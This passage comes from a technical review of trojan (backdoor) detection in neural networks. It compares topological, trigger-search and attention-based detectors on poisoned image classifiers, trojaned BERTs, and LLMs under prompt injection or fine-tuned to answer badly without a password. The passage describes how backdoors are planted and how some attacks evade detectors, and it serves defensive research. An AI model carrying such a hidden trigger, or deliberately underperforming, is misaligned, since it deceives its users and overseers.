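Zheng and colleagues then tested the idea on all 140 networks, using only stamped images. They measured a link's length as the number of layers between its two neurons. The links that merge pieces, up to 1,000 per network, were longer on average in trojaned networks (p < 0.001). For each network's 500 most persistent loops, they averaged the length of each loop's longest link. This average was also higher in trojaned networks, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.017).

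Most trojaned networks did not show the effect clearly. Zheng and colleagues report that only about 10 of the 70 had long short cuts in their top loops, and say they have not yet studied how these networks differ from the rest. Chen's slides give the number as "at least a handful". All 70 networks had working backdoors, so if short cuts were the usual mechanism, they should appear in most of the 70.

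Identifying the links also involves some choice, because many different loops can surround the same persistent hole, just as a rope can circle a lake close to the shore or far from it. The computer returns one loop, and another might avoid the long link. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the loops are not unique. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still cites the finding, listing connections between shallow and deep layers among the properties that topological measurements appear to capture. The detector does not depend on the explanation, because it uses the thresholds in the diagram and ignores which layers the neurons belong to.

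### How many images are enough

Correlations calculated from a limited number of images contain some error, and so do the diagrams built from them. Zheng and colleagues prove that with enough independently chosen images, all the estimated diagrams will, with high probability, be close to the ones that unlimited images would give. The proof relies on a known stability theorem, by which the bottleneck distance between the estimated and true diagrams is at most ε if every correlation is within ε of its true value.

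The required number of images grows only logarithmically with the number of networks and neurons, but halving the error takes four times as many images. For 140 networks with 1,496 neurons each, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 36,000 images in the best case, which assumes that every neuron is as active as the theorem's limits allow.

The number of images required rises when any neuron is quiet. The formula divides by the fourth power of the lowest average activity of any neuron, measured by its squared activations, so halving that activity multiplies the number of images by 16. The neurons that react to a trigger may be among the quietest in the network on clean images, so the guarantee may be weakest for the neurons that matter most for detecting a trojan. The formula gives a worst-case bound, though, and far fewer images may work in practice.

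The theorem covers only measurement error. With enough images, a large measured difference between a trojaned and a clean network is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. Only experiments can show whether trojaned networks generally differ from clean ones.

### The detector

A defender has no stamped images and perhaps only a few clean ones. Zheng and colleagues create more inputs by setting a randomly chosen pixel in a clean image to a random value and repeating this many times. They feed all the altered images to the network and calculate the correlations and persistence diagrams as before.

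Changing a pixel will almost never reproduce the trigger, so the detector has to rely on the backdoor's effects on the network's response to other small changes. The sample-size theorem does not help much here because, at best, it would guarantee accurate diagrams for the altered images, and these may differ from the diagrams for images stamped with the trigger.

The detector takes 12 measurements from the diagrams. They include the greatest persistence, the average threshold at which pieces or loops disappear, and the average midpoint between appearing and disappearing. The published supplement does not list all 12, but the code is public. A small neural network uses the 12 numbers to classify a model as clean or trojaned. Zheng and colleagues train it on the measurements of reference models.

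The main experiments used four collections of 120 to 140 networks, half of them trojaned. Two collections classified MNIST digits and two classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker poisoned 20% of the data with a trigger shaped like a backwards lambda, placed in a random corner of images from one source class. The backdoors succeeded at least 95% of the time on digits and 87% on photographs. Clean and trojaned networks had the same average accuracy on clean images.

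The published paper adds a fifth collection with a different attack, which leaves all the training labels correct. The attacker makes images of the target class harder to recognise and adds a nearly invisible mark to their corners, so that the network learns to rely on the mark. Zheng and colleagues also tested the detector on the public first round of TrojAI, the US trojan-detection programme. The networks in that round classify artificial traffic signs into five classes, and the triggers are random polygons that work on every class.

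### Comparison with other detectors

The published AUCs, averaged over five repetitions, are as follows.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | DFTND | ULP | Raw correlations | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Digits, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Photographs, DenseNet-121 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
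| Photographs, correct-label attack | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojAI round 1, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.62 | – | 0.87 |
| TrojAI round 1, DenseNet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 | – | 0.69 |

The topological detector has the highest AUC in every row except one, where it ties with raw correlations. On the TrojAI DenseNets, its AUC lead is small, and ULP has higher accuracy, at 63% against 62%.

These figures come from small tests. Zheng and colleagues trained each detector on 80% of a collection and tested it on the remaining 20%, or 24 of 120 networks. With 12 trojaned and 12 clean networks, a single trojaned network scoring below every clean one would misrank 12 of the 144 pairs and lower the AUC by 0.08. Repeating the split five times helps, but the repetitions draw on the same 120 networks, so the spread between repetitions probably understates how much the result would vary on new networks.

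Within each of the four main collections, the trojaned networks also all had triggers of the same shape, so the detector was tested on a shape it had been trained on. The TrojAI networks have varied triggers, as a defender would expect in practice, and the AUCs on them are lower. The difference in triggers may explain part of the drop, though the datasets and networks differ too.

#### Neural Cleanse

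The main collections put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage because they use source-specific triggers. When Tang and colleagues tested it on 1,376 traffic-sign networks with source-specific backdoors, it flagged the true target class in only 89 (6.5%). However, they trained those networks with cover images, a step that Zheng and colleagues do not describe. Without cover images, a trigger often also works on images from other classes, so the disadvantage may be smaller in the main collections than in Tang and colleagues' test.

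In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) tested a better-matched search on networks with source-specific triggers. They searched every pair of source and target classes for a patch of known size. The AUC was 0.94 on digits, far above the 0.48 and 0.64 in the table, but only 0.59 on photographs. Although the networks were different, the comparison suggests that the topological detector's advantage over trigger search is larger on photographs than on digits.

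Neural Cleanse's low scores on the TrojAI data, 0.56 and 0.42 in the table, cannot be due to the source class, because the triggers in that data work on every class. Zheng and colleagues ran it with its default settings, and its outlier rule had only five classes to compare, too few for a reliable median or typical deviation. The tuned trigger inversion that Reese and colleagues describe did far better in the programme's early image rounds. The table's scores therefore show that default Neural Cleanse does badly on this data, but they are weak evidence about trigger search in general.

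#### DFTND

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces DFTND, a detector that needs no clean images. It starts from any image, even random noise, and searches for the small change that most strongly excites the neurons just before the final layers. In a trojaned network, this change tends to activate the backdoor, so the target class's score rises sharply. The detector flags the network if any class's score rises by more than a set threshold.

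Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 on 10 clean networks and 10 trojaned with triggers that work on any image. In three rows of the table, the AUC is exactly 0.50, with no variation across the five repetitions. Even random guesses would vary a little on such small test sets. The AUC would stay at 0.50 if the detector gave every network the same verdict, so the cause may be a poorly set threshold.

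The same paper presents a stronger detector for defenders who have a few clean images, as Zheng and colleagues assume. For each class, it finds one change that works on many images and separate changes for individual images. In a trojaned network, both kinds of change tend to use the backdoor when they lead to the target class, so they excite similar neurons. This detector correctly identified 82 of 85 trojaned networks and 84 of 85 clean ones, compared with 48 and 54 for Neural Cleanse. Zheng and colleagues call the method they tested "data-limited", but its abbreviation and their description fit the version without images, so their comparison seems to omit the stronger detector.

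#### ULP

Kolouri and colleagues' universal litmus patterns (ULPs) are artificial images, usually ten or fewer, used to test a network for trojans. Training adjusts the images' pixels and a simple classifier together, so that the classifier can identify trojaned networks from the scores they give the images. Checking a new network then takes milliseconds.

Like the topological detector, ULP learns from reference models. Kolouri and colleagues trained it on 800 to 1,000 networks per dataset and achieved AUCs of about 1.00 on digits and photographs and 0.90 to 0.96 on traffic signs. Their triggers were source-specific and differed between the training and test networks. Zheng and colleagues had only about 100 training networks in each of their collections, so ULP's lower scores there may be mostly due to a lack of data. Topology would still have one advantage, because it got much better results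 from the same small number of networks.

Kolouri and colleagues also found that a very simple test can look good on laboratory networks. They fed heavily poisoned digit classifiers and clean ones a single image of random noise, then trained a second classifier on the resulting scores, which gave an AUC of 0.94. With one poisoned image for every hundred clean ones, the noise test's accuracy dropped to about 60%, while ULP's stayed above 95%. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data in their main collections, so it would be useful to know how well the topological detector works against a lighter attack.

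#### Raw correlations

To test whether the topology adds anything to the raw correlations, Zheng and colleagues train a baseline classifier on eight numbers that summarise the correlation matrix. Five are the matrix's largest singular values, which describe its strongest overall patterns. The other three measure its total size after removing correlations below various cut-offs. The baseline's AUC is 0.55 to 0.81 in the four main collections, well below the topological detector's.

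Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that inspecting the correlation matrix directly cannot capture the short cuts. The result supports only the narrower claim that 12 topological measurements work better than these eight numbers. A baseline that recorded, for example, the strongest correlations between distant layers would test their conclusion more directly. The eight numbers were enough for a perfect AUC on the correct-label attack. There are no results for raw correlations on the TrojAI data, so the benefit of topology is untested on the most varied triggers.

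### Computation and reference models

The number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For 1,496 neurons, Zheng and colleagues report a total of 558,013,236 neurons, links and triangles, which counts every possible combination of one, two or three neurons. Even a small image classifier produces more than 1,496 activations, so a calculation of this size has to use a sample or a summary of them.

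They reduce the computation by discarding links longer than the threshold at which the last loop disappears. In one network this left 664,494 elements, and the calculation took less than half a second. The average calculation took 28 seconds on one processor core, and the slowest example they list took about two and a half minutes, on a machine with 250 gigabytes of memory. These times include tracing the loops back to individual neurons, which the detector does not need. For networks of this size, the topological calculation takes less time than many of the trigger searches that Neural Cleanse runs on large face-recognition networks.

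Preparing reference models takes much more work. To check one downloaded ResNet as Zheng and colleagues did, a defender would first train about 100 others on similar data and plant backdoors in half of them. Chen assumes in the problem statement that the defender already has labelled clean and trojaned networks. Neural Cleanse and both detectors from Wang, Zhang and colleagues can run without them, although a defender may still want some labelled models to set a threshold.

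Wang, Zhang and colleagues also question whether detectors trained on reference models will work on unfamiliar architectures, and Chen lists this as an open challenge. Kolouri and colleagues tested this for ULP on traffic signs and found that their patterns still worked on other types of network, but less well. Patterns trained on networks with seven-pixel-wide triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with five-pixel ones, and the reverse gave 0.80. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested their detector within one collection at a time, so their results do not show how well a topological signature learned from one kind of network works on another.

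## Later tests of the topological signature

A network trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass may recognise a cow only when there is grass around it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, because the network learns a rule that fits its training data but isn't the one anyone wanted. A backdoor is also a shortcut, but an attacker supplies the misleading pattern. If shortcuts in general produce the loops that Zheng and colleagues found, an untampered network could have those loops too.

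*Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) applied the same construction to networks with backdoors, networks trained on deliberately spoiled data, and networks with a gender bias. Dolatabadi and colleagues hope to find one tool that reveals every kind of shortcut, so they welcome any overlap between the three. The overlap is a problem for a defender who wants to know whether someone tampered with a network.

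### Eight backdoor attacks

For each of eight attacks, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and another 70 on clean data. For each network, they averaged the persistence of the five most persistent loops. The last column below estimates how well this average alone would detect trojaned networks. The estimate uses each group's mean and standard deviation and assumes the values are roughly normally distributed.

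| Attack | Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Persistence of top five loops | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.5% | 0.099 ± 0.025 | – |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 90.4% | 0.108 ± 0.036 | 0.58 |
| Blended | Translucent image | 90.6% | 0.119 ± 0.029 | 0.70 |
| PhysicalBA | Patch that survives changes in position and size | 93.5% | 0.127 ± 0.029 | 0.77 |
| Refool | Reflection, as if in glass | 91.0% | 0.138 ± 0.038 | 0.80 |
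| ISSBA | Invisible noise, different for each image | 94.4% | 0.155 ± 0.026 | 0.94 |
| IAD | Visible pattern, different for each image | 93.9% | 0.164 ± 0.034 | 0.94 |
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 91.2% | 0.176 ± 0.032 | 0.97 |
| Label-consistent | Patch on images with correct labels | 91.5% | 0.195 ± 0.029 | 0.99 |

The average for each of the eight attacks is above the clean average, and for seven of them the gap is far too large to be chance. The exception is WaNet, whose backdoor works 98.6% of the time but whose figures give a p-value of about 0.09 in a t-test. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that almost all backdoor attacks leave a topological signature, which is fair as a statement about averages. But for half the attacks, this measurement would be mediocre or worse at judging whether a single network is trojaned. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not train a detector, and the 12 measurements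 that Zheng and colleagues combine might do better than one.

Fixed patches leave some of the strongest signatures, while the warp and the translucent image, which slightly alter the whole picture, leave the weakest. This fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation that a few pixels have to override everything else in the image. ISSBA fits less well, because its noise also covers the whole picture but leaves a stronger signature than those two.

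Differences in training may also affect some of the comparisons. The PhysicalBA, ISSBA and IAD networks are two to three percentage points more accurate on clean images than the clean networks, and accuracy within each group varies by only about 0.3 points. Poisoning shouldn't make a network better at its ordinary task, so those three groups probably had a different training recipe, which could change the correlations between neurons by itself. The BadNets and label-consistent networks match the clean ones in accuracy, so their results are more reliable.

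The doubt matters most for IAD. Neural Cleanse misses that attack, so a topological detector that caught it would be useful. WaNet is hard for both methods to detect.

### Shortcuts in networks without a backdoor

Unlearnable examples are training images altered imperceptibly so that a network trained on them performs badly on normal images. People can use them to stop companies from training on their photographs. Dolatabadi and colleagues made unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 with six methods and trained 70 ResNet-18s on each version. These networks labelled every training image correctly but only 13% to 22% of clean test images. Loops in the clean networks had an average persistence of 0.022, while the averages for the six groups trained on unlearnable images ranged from 0.028 to 0.044.

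With DenseNet-121, another image classifier, the result reversed for four of the six unlearnable groups. These averaged 0.024 or 0.025, below the clean networks' 0.027, while the other two averaged about 0.029 and 0.030. With 70 networks in each group, none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. A detector that had learned from ResNets to treat longer-lived loops as a sign of a shortcut would misclassify most of these DenseNets.

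Dolatabadi and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the total distance points must move to match one persistence diagram to another. The distance from a clean network was larger for all six unlearnable groups on both architectures. It therefore seems to be a more consistent indicator of whether a network is unusual, but it doesn't show why.

Networks this inaccurate would rarely cause false alarms in practice, because anyone who tested them would discard them. Biased networks are more worrying because they work well enough to use. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to recognise attributes such as blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which many attributes correlate with gender. They compared ordinary training with a method designed to reduce the bias. On the group they classified least accurately, the blonde-hair networks reached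 54.8% accuracy with ordinary training and 78.2% with the debiasing method.

The ordinary networks had more persistent loops than the debiased ones for all ten attributes tested. For blonde hair, the top-five average was 0.138 with ordinary training and 0.088 with debiasing. By the same estimate as in the table, this measurement would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.84, which is higher than its AUC for Blended, PhysicalBA or Refool. The gap was small for some other attributes. Networks that judged whether a face was young averaged 0.095 with ordinary training and 0.089 with debiasing.

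In the CIFAR-10 results, a persistence threshold of 0.133 would catch about 91% of the BadNets networks and wrongly flag about 9% of the clean ones. If an untrojaned network had a shortcut that raised its persistence by the same proportion as in the blonde-hair networks, the clean average of 0.099 would become 0.155, and the threshold would wrongly flag the typical network with that shortcut.

This is an illustration, not a measured false-alarm rate. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn against comparing raw persistence values between different models. The debiasing method may also shorten loops for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Most attributes had only ten networks of each kind. Still, the biased networks came from ordinary training on a standard dataset, with no attacker involved. The US programme on trojan detection ran into the same ambiguity.

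A detector might learn to tell backdoors from other shortcuts if its reference models included many clean networks with shortcuts. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Dolatabadi and colleagues tried this. Until someone does, when a topological detector flags a network, that is better evidence that the network has a shortcut than that someone attacked it.

Ordinary fine-tuning may be another source of false alarms. Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, compared image classifiers before and after fine-tuning and found that their topology stayed similar in the early layers but diverged in the middle and final ones. That analysis used images as points, not neurons, so the finding may not carry over to correlation loops. The choice of inputs could also matter. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution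 Detection* uses a topological measure to recognise ordinary shifts in input data, which suggests that a defender should test the suspect and reference models on the same images.

### TED follows one input through the layers

*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TED, which uses no reference models. TED tries to decide whether each input to a deployed model carries a trigger, rather than whether the model itself is trojaned. "Topology" here refers only to which inputs are near which, and TED doesn't use persistent homology.

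In the earlier example, a trojaned network labels a stamped 9 as 0. In the early layers, which respond to shapes and textures, the stamped 9's activations should resemble those of other 9s. Near the output they must resemble those of 0s, or the network would not label the image 0. An ordinary 0's activations should resemble those of other 0s through most of the network.

To measure this, the defender stores some clean, labelled images. When a new input arrives, the network predicts its class. At each layer, the defender sorts the stored images by the distance between their activations and the new input's, then records the rank of the first image from the predicted class. With 1,000 stored digits, an ordinary 0 might produce the ranks 2, 1, 1, 1, while the stamped 9 might produce 150, 90, 20, 1. Ranks are easier to compare across layers than distances, because layers differ in their number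 of neurons.

TED checks the sequence of ranks with an outlier test based on principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the sequences of clean images vary. TED flags an input whose sequence doesn't follow those patterns.

Mo and colleagues also designed a difficult attack to test it on, called SSDT. A second network generates a different trigger for each image, and the backdoor works only when an image from one source class carries its own trigger. To enforce this, training also includes two kinds of correctly labeled images: triggered images from other classes, much like Tang and colleagues' cover images, and images carrying a trigger made for a different image. The attack succeeded on 98.4% to 99.5% of images from the source class.

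The tests covered digits, ten-class photographs and traffic signs. Each detector had 1,000 clean images and a threshold intended to flag 5% of clean inputs. On all three datasets, TED caught every image that activated the backdoor and flagged between 4.6% and 5.5% of clean images. STRIP, which overlays other pictures on the input and checks whether the prediction changes, caught at most 0.5%. Beatrix, which examines correlations among internal features, caught 82.5% to 100%. But on photographs and traffic signs it also flagged 47% and 63% of triggered images from classes the backdoor didn't affect, compared with at most 4% for TED. Mo and colleagues count those as false alarms because the network labelled the images correctly, though a defender might want them flagged because an attacker had still tampered with the input.

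TED can reveal a trojan only when it is run on a triggered input. Someone who wants to check a downloaded model before using it will learn nothing from running TED on clean images, and TED can't detect the trojan until an attacker uses the trigger. It also needs every layer's activations for every input, so it suits someone who runs the model on their own machines. A 5% false-alarm rate means stopping one ordinary input in 20, which may be too many for a busy system.

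### TED++ and scarce clean data

TED was first tested with a fairly large number of clean images and only a few attacks. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested TED on nine attacks with far fewer images and found that it performed poorly on some of them. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED's AUC was 0.62 for Ada-Blend, an attack designed to make triggered and clean activations look alike, and 0.69 for the source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues. These AUCs measure how well a detector ranks triggered inputs above clean ones within a trojaned model, so they aren't comparable with AUCs for distinguishing trojaned models from clean ones.

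Le and colleagues attribute the problem to TED's use of ranks, which ignore how far away the nearest neighbour is. A triggered image can have activations unlike those of any clean image, but some stored image must still be the nearest. If that image happens to come from the target class, TED records a perfect rank. This is more likely when there are few stored images.

TED++ adds a distance limit. It uses the spacing of the clean activations to estimate how far an ordinary image of the predicted class should be from its neighbours at each layer. If the input is farther than that from the nearest stored image of its predicted class, TED++ replaces its rank with the worst possible one, which is 50 if there are 50 stored images. The outlier test is unchanged.

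The average AUCs over the nine attacks show how much this helps when clean images run short.

| Clean images per class | TED, photographs | TED++, photographs | TED, traffic signs | TED++, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

With two images per class, TED sometimes did worse than guessing. Its AUC for the translucent-image attack on traffic signs was 0.14, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones. With five images per class on photographs, however, the original TED did better than TED++ on the same attack (0.99 against 0.92) and on WaNet (0.97 against 0.92).

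Le and colleagues also ran four attacks on a dataset with 200 classes, using five clean images per class. TED++ averaged 0.89 and TED 0.69. IBD-PSC, which amplifies activations inside the network and checks whether the prediction holds, beat TED++ on three of the attacks but scored 0.34 on the fourth, SSDT, where TED++ scored 0.79.

TED++ needs at least two clean images from a class to judge inputs that the network assigns to it. When a class is missing, it substitutes the most likely class that it has images for. With 40% of the classes missing, the average AUC on photographs fell from 0.97 to 0.88. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking could require a lot of computation in very deep networks.

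An attacker who knows about TED can also train against it. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes attacks that distort the neighbour relations TED depends on, and proposes a modified version of TED to resist them. Le and colleagues argue that poisoned inputs always follow a different path from benign ones and that nobody has yet made the two perfectly inseparable. This covers only the attacks people have tried so far and doesn't rule out a better one.

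### Attention in trojaned language models

BERT and most later language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads compute weights that set how much each token draws on every other token. These weights form a graph, with tokens as the points and attention as the links. *The Topological BERT* (2022) applies persistent homology to such graphs to classify text rather than to detect trojans. It finds that 10 of BERT's 144 heads are enough to keep both the classifier's accuracy and its robustness to adversarial attacks.

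*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) uses attention more directly, without topology. It examines attention heads that focus on particular tokens, such as meaningful words or the separators that mark the end of a text. On clean inputs, these heads appear in both clean and trojaned models. When the input to a trojaned model contains the trigger, their attention often shifts to it. Among models trained on film reviews, 79% of the trojaned ones showed this shift in at least one head that normally focuses on meaningful words, compared with 10% of the clean ones. For heads that focus on separators, the shares were 86% and 1%.

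The drift appears only when the trigger is present, so a defender needs candidate triggers to test. AttenTD, a detector described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), begins with a trigger search, looking for characters, words or phrases that make the model misclassify many clean sentences when added to them. It then inserts each candidate on its own and checks whether attention drifts towards it. If any candidate passes both tests, AttenTD classifies the model as trojaned.

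The second test addresses the false-alarm problem more directly than correlation loops do. A few words may flip a clean sentiment classifier's output, and a search will find them, but the model's attention is less likely to shift to those words than to a planted trigger. The test still depends on the search finding a good candidate trigger. Later work on leaked training data similarly uses attention patterns to rank possible triggers.

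### Persistent homology in larger language models

No published experiment appears to have used persistent homology to sort large language models into clean and trojaned ones. The closest is *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025), which studied six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each point in its analysis represents a prompt rather than a neuron, and records a layer's activations at the prompt's last token. The analysis describes the shape of a cloud of thousands of these points.

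Most of their experiments concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. They compared batches of 4,096 clean prompts with batches of 4,096 prompts containing injected instructions. The injected batches were more spread out and usually had fewer loops, which tended to form later and last longer. A simple classifier using these features separated the batches perfectly in every model.

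That result provides little evidence about finding trojans, because the model is the same in both conditions and the researchers had already sorted the prompts. Topology also wasn't necessary for telling the two kinds of prompt apart. In Mistral 7B, ordinary linear classifiers identified individual prompts with at least 99.5% accuracy from the eighth layer onwards, while the topological method needed thousands at a time. Fay and colleagues present their features mainly as a way to understand how the two conditions differ.

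Fay and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. The password acts as a trigger, but for good behaviour instead of bad. In LLaMA, loops formed later without the password than with it in all five layers measured. In Mistral, they formed later without the password in the two shallowest layers measured, but earlier in the three deeper ones. Fay and colleagues describe the signature as consistent across architectures and attacks, but the password results do not support that for backdoors. As with the unlearnable DenseNets, anyone using the signature for detection would need to know which direction to expect for the particular model.

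In a separate analysis, Fay and colleagues treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activations in two layers. In neighbouring layers, clean and injected prompts gave different shapes, and the difference disappeared when the neurons were shuffled. With a gap of ten layers, the real and shuffled results largely overlapped. The analysis therefore showed little sign of the long-range links that Zheng and colleagues reported in trojaned image classifiers, though Fay and colleagues tested injected prompts and used a different measure.

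## Trigger search with a topological constraint

Persistent homology can describe both networks and candidate triggers. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses it to steer a trigger search towards patterns that form one connected patch. Chao Chen co-developed both this method, also called TopoTrigger, and the correlation detector.

### Why a plain search scatters pixels

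Neural Cleanse's size penalty is the same for 16 scattered pixels as for 16 pixels that form a square. The search strengthens whichever pixels help change the label, wherever they are. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran a search of this kind on one clean and one trojaned traffic-sign classifier. Many of the patterns unrelated to the planted trigger were extremely scattered or very large, and some covered the sign.

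*TABOR* discourages scattered triggers with a smoothness penalty, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. For an opaque mask, this equals the length of the mask's outline in pixel edges, so a four-by-four square has a penalty of 16 and 16 isolated pixels have a penalty of 64. But the penalty can be higher for a connected trigger than for a disconnected one with the same number of pixels. A single line of 16 pixels has a penalty of 34, while two separate blocks of two by four pixels have a total penalty of 24. Hu and colleagues wanted to allow a connected trigger of any shape, so they penalise separate pieces directly.

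### Which pieces the loss suppresses

Think of the mask as a landscape in which each pixel's value is its height. Here the threshold falls from 1 to 0, and the structure consists of the pixels at or above it. A piece appears at its peak and disappears at the highest pass to a piece with a higher peak, so its persistence is the height of the peak minus that of the pass. The topological loss is

L_topo(m) = Σ (peak − pass)²

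where the sum covers every piece except the most persistent one. A mask with a single piece has a loss of zero.

Suppose a mask is empty except for a row of five pixels with values 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5. It has three bright regions.

| Region | Appears at | Merges at | Persistence | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | exempt |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
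| Right | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The loss is 0.25. The right region is dimmer than the middle one but contributes more because a deeper gap separates it from the rest.

The loss is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can reduce it along with the rest of the search. Each step lowers the peaks of the middle and right regions and raises the passes beside them. With a step size of 0.1 and no other terms, the row becomes 0.9, 0.46, 0.64, 0.18 and 0.42, and the loss falls to 0.09. Further steps bring the row close to 0.9, 0.55, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.3, a single piece sloping down from the left.

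On its own, the topological loss fills gaps as much as it flattens peaks. Whether a region fades or joins its neighbour depends on the width of the gap between them and on the rest of the objective, which keeps pixels that help to change the label and shrinks those that don't. Each step raises only one pixel in a gap, so bridging ten empty pixels takes at least ten steps, while the peak beyond the gap drops at every step. An isolated bright pixel will therefore usually fade before a bridge can form.

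The left region is exempt from the loss only because it is the most persistent. If the real trigger were on the right, the loss would penalize it, which is one reason to run the search more than once.

### The full objective

For each clean image x, the search minimises

L = L_flip + λ₁L_div + λ₂L_topo + R(m)

over the mask m and pattern δ, using the same stamping formula as Neural Cleanse. L_flip is the probability that the network still gives the stamped image its original label. Neural Cleanse pushes images towards a chosen class, but this term only pushes an image away from its own class. The search therefore doesn't have to try every possible target. The drawback is that it may turn a 9 into a 4, because 4 is the easiest label to reach, when the attacker's target is 0.

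The diversity loss is meant to make up for this. Hu and colleagues run three searches per image, and in the i-th search

L_div = −Σ ‖mδ − mⱼδⱼ‖

where the sum covers the earlier searches j. The minus sign means that the loss falls as the new candidate moves away from the previous ones. The distance is between pixels rather than labels, so two different patches could still both turn the 9 into a 4.

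R(m) adds the mask's average value to the standard deviations of its horizontal and vertical positions, which favours small masks whose pixels are close together. Hu and colleagues found that R(m) alone still left scattered patterns. They set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10. With the topological loss, a search took about 30 steps to find a reasonable trigger, compared with about 50 without it.

A compact pattern that changes the label may exploit an ordinary weakness in the model or hide the object in the picture, rather than being a trojan trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network on reference models to make the final decision. For each candidate, the network receives the label-flipping and diversity losses, the mask's size, position and spread, the topological loss, and the number and sizes of the pieces. It processes each candidate separately, averages the results and converts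 the average into a score for the whole model.

### Results on six collections

Hu and colleagues tested the method on digit and photograph classifiers trojaned with square triggers, and on the first four public rounds of TrojAI, each with 1,000 to 1,104 traffic-sign networks. Half the networks in each collection were trojaned. Round 1 uses polygon triggers. Rounds 2 and 3 add Instagram-style colour filters and triggers that work on only one or two source classes, and round 3 also includes networks trained to resist adversarial examples. In round 4, each trigger turns one source class into one target class, and a network can have several triggers.

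The baselines include ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and measures the effect on the prediction, and the stronger of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' two detectors, the data-limited one. The table gives AUCs.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | ABS | TABOR | ULP | Data-limited | TopoTrigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Photographs | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
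| TrojAI round 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Much of this lead comes from training on labelled models, which only one of the five baselines, ULP, also does. When Hu and colleagues replaced their trained classifier with an outlier test like Neural Cleanse's, their AUC on round 4 fell from 0.92 to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse. They acknowledge that the labelled models explain part of their advantage.

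K-Arm, a stronger competitor with no topological term, also performed about as well as Hu and colleagues' method. It is a trigger search that spends most of its time on the labels whose masks are shrinking fastest. On the four TrojAI rounds, K-Arm's published accuracies were 0.90, 0.89, 0.91 and 0.89, and Hu and colleagues' were 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, under slightly different test conditions.

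The ablations measure more directly what each term adds. These AUCs are for round 4, with different numbers of reference models.

| Reference models | All terms | No topological loss | No diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 800 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The topological loss adds 0.03 to 0.06. With 800 reference models, its contribution is smaller than the standard deviation across test splits (0.06), but it helped at all six reference-set sizes that Hu and colleagues tried, so the effect is probably real. The diversity loss seems to add more, at 0.07 to 0.09, but removing it also meant running one search instead of three. Hu and colleagues don't report a test with three searches from different random starting points and no diversity loss, which might have recovered some of the difference.

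The topological loss might help less than expected because scattered patterns can be evidence that a network is clean, and a loss that makes every candidate compact may remove some of that evidence. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) describes trigger searches on encoders, networks that convert images into numerical features for other networks to use. The patterns found on clean encoders spread across almost the whole image, while those found on trojaned encoders clustered near the planted patch.

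### Triggers that are not compact

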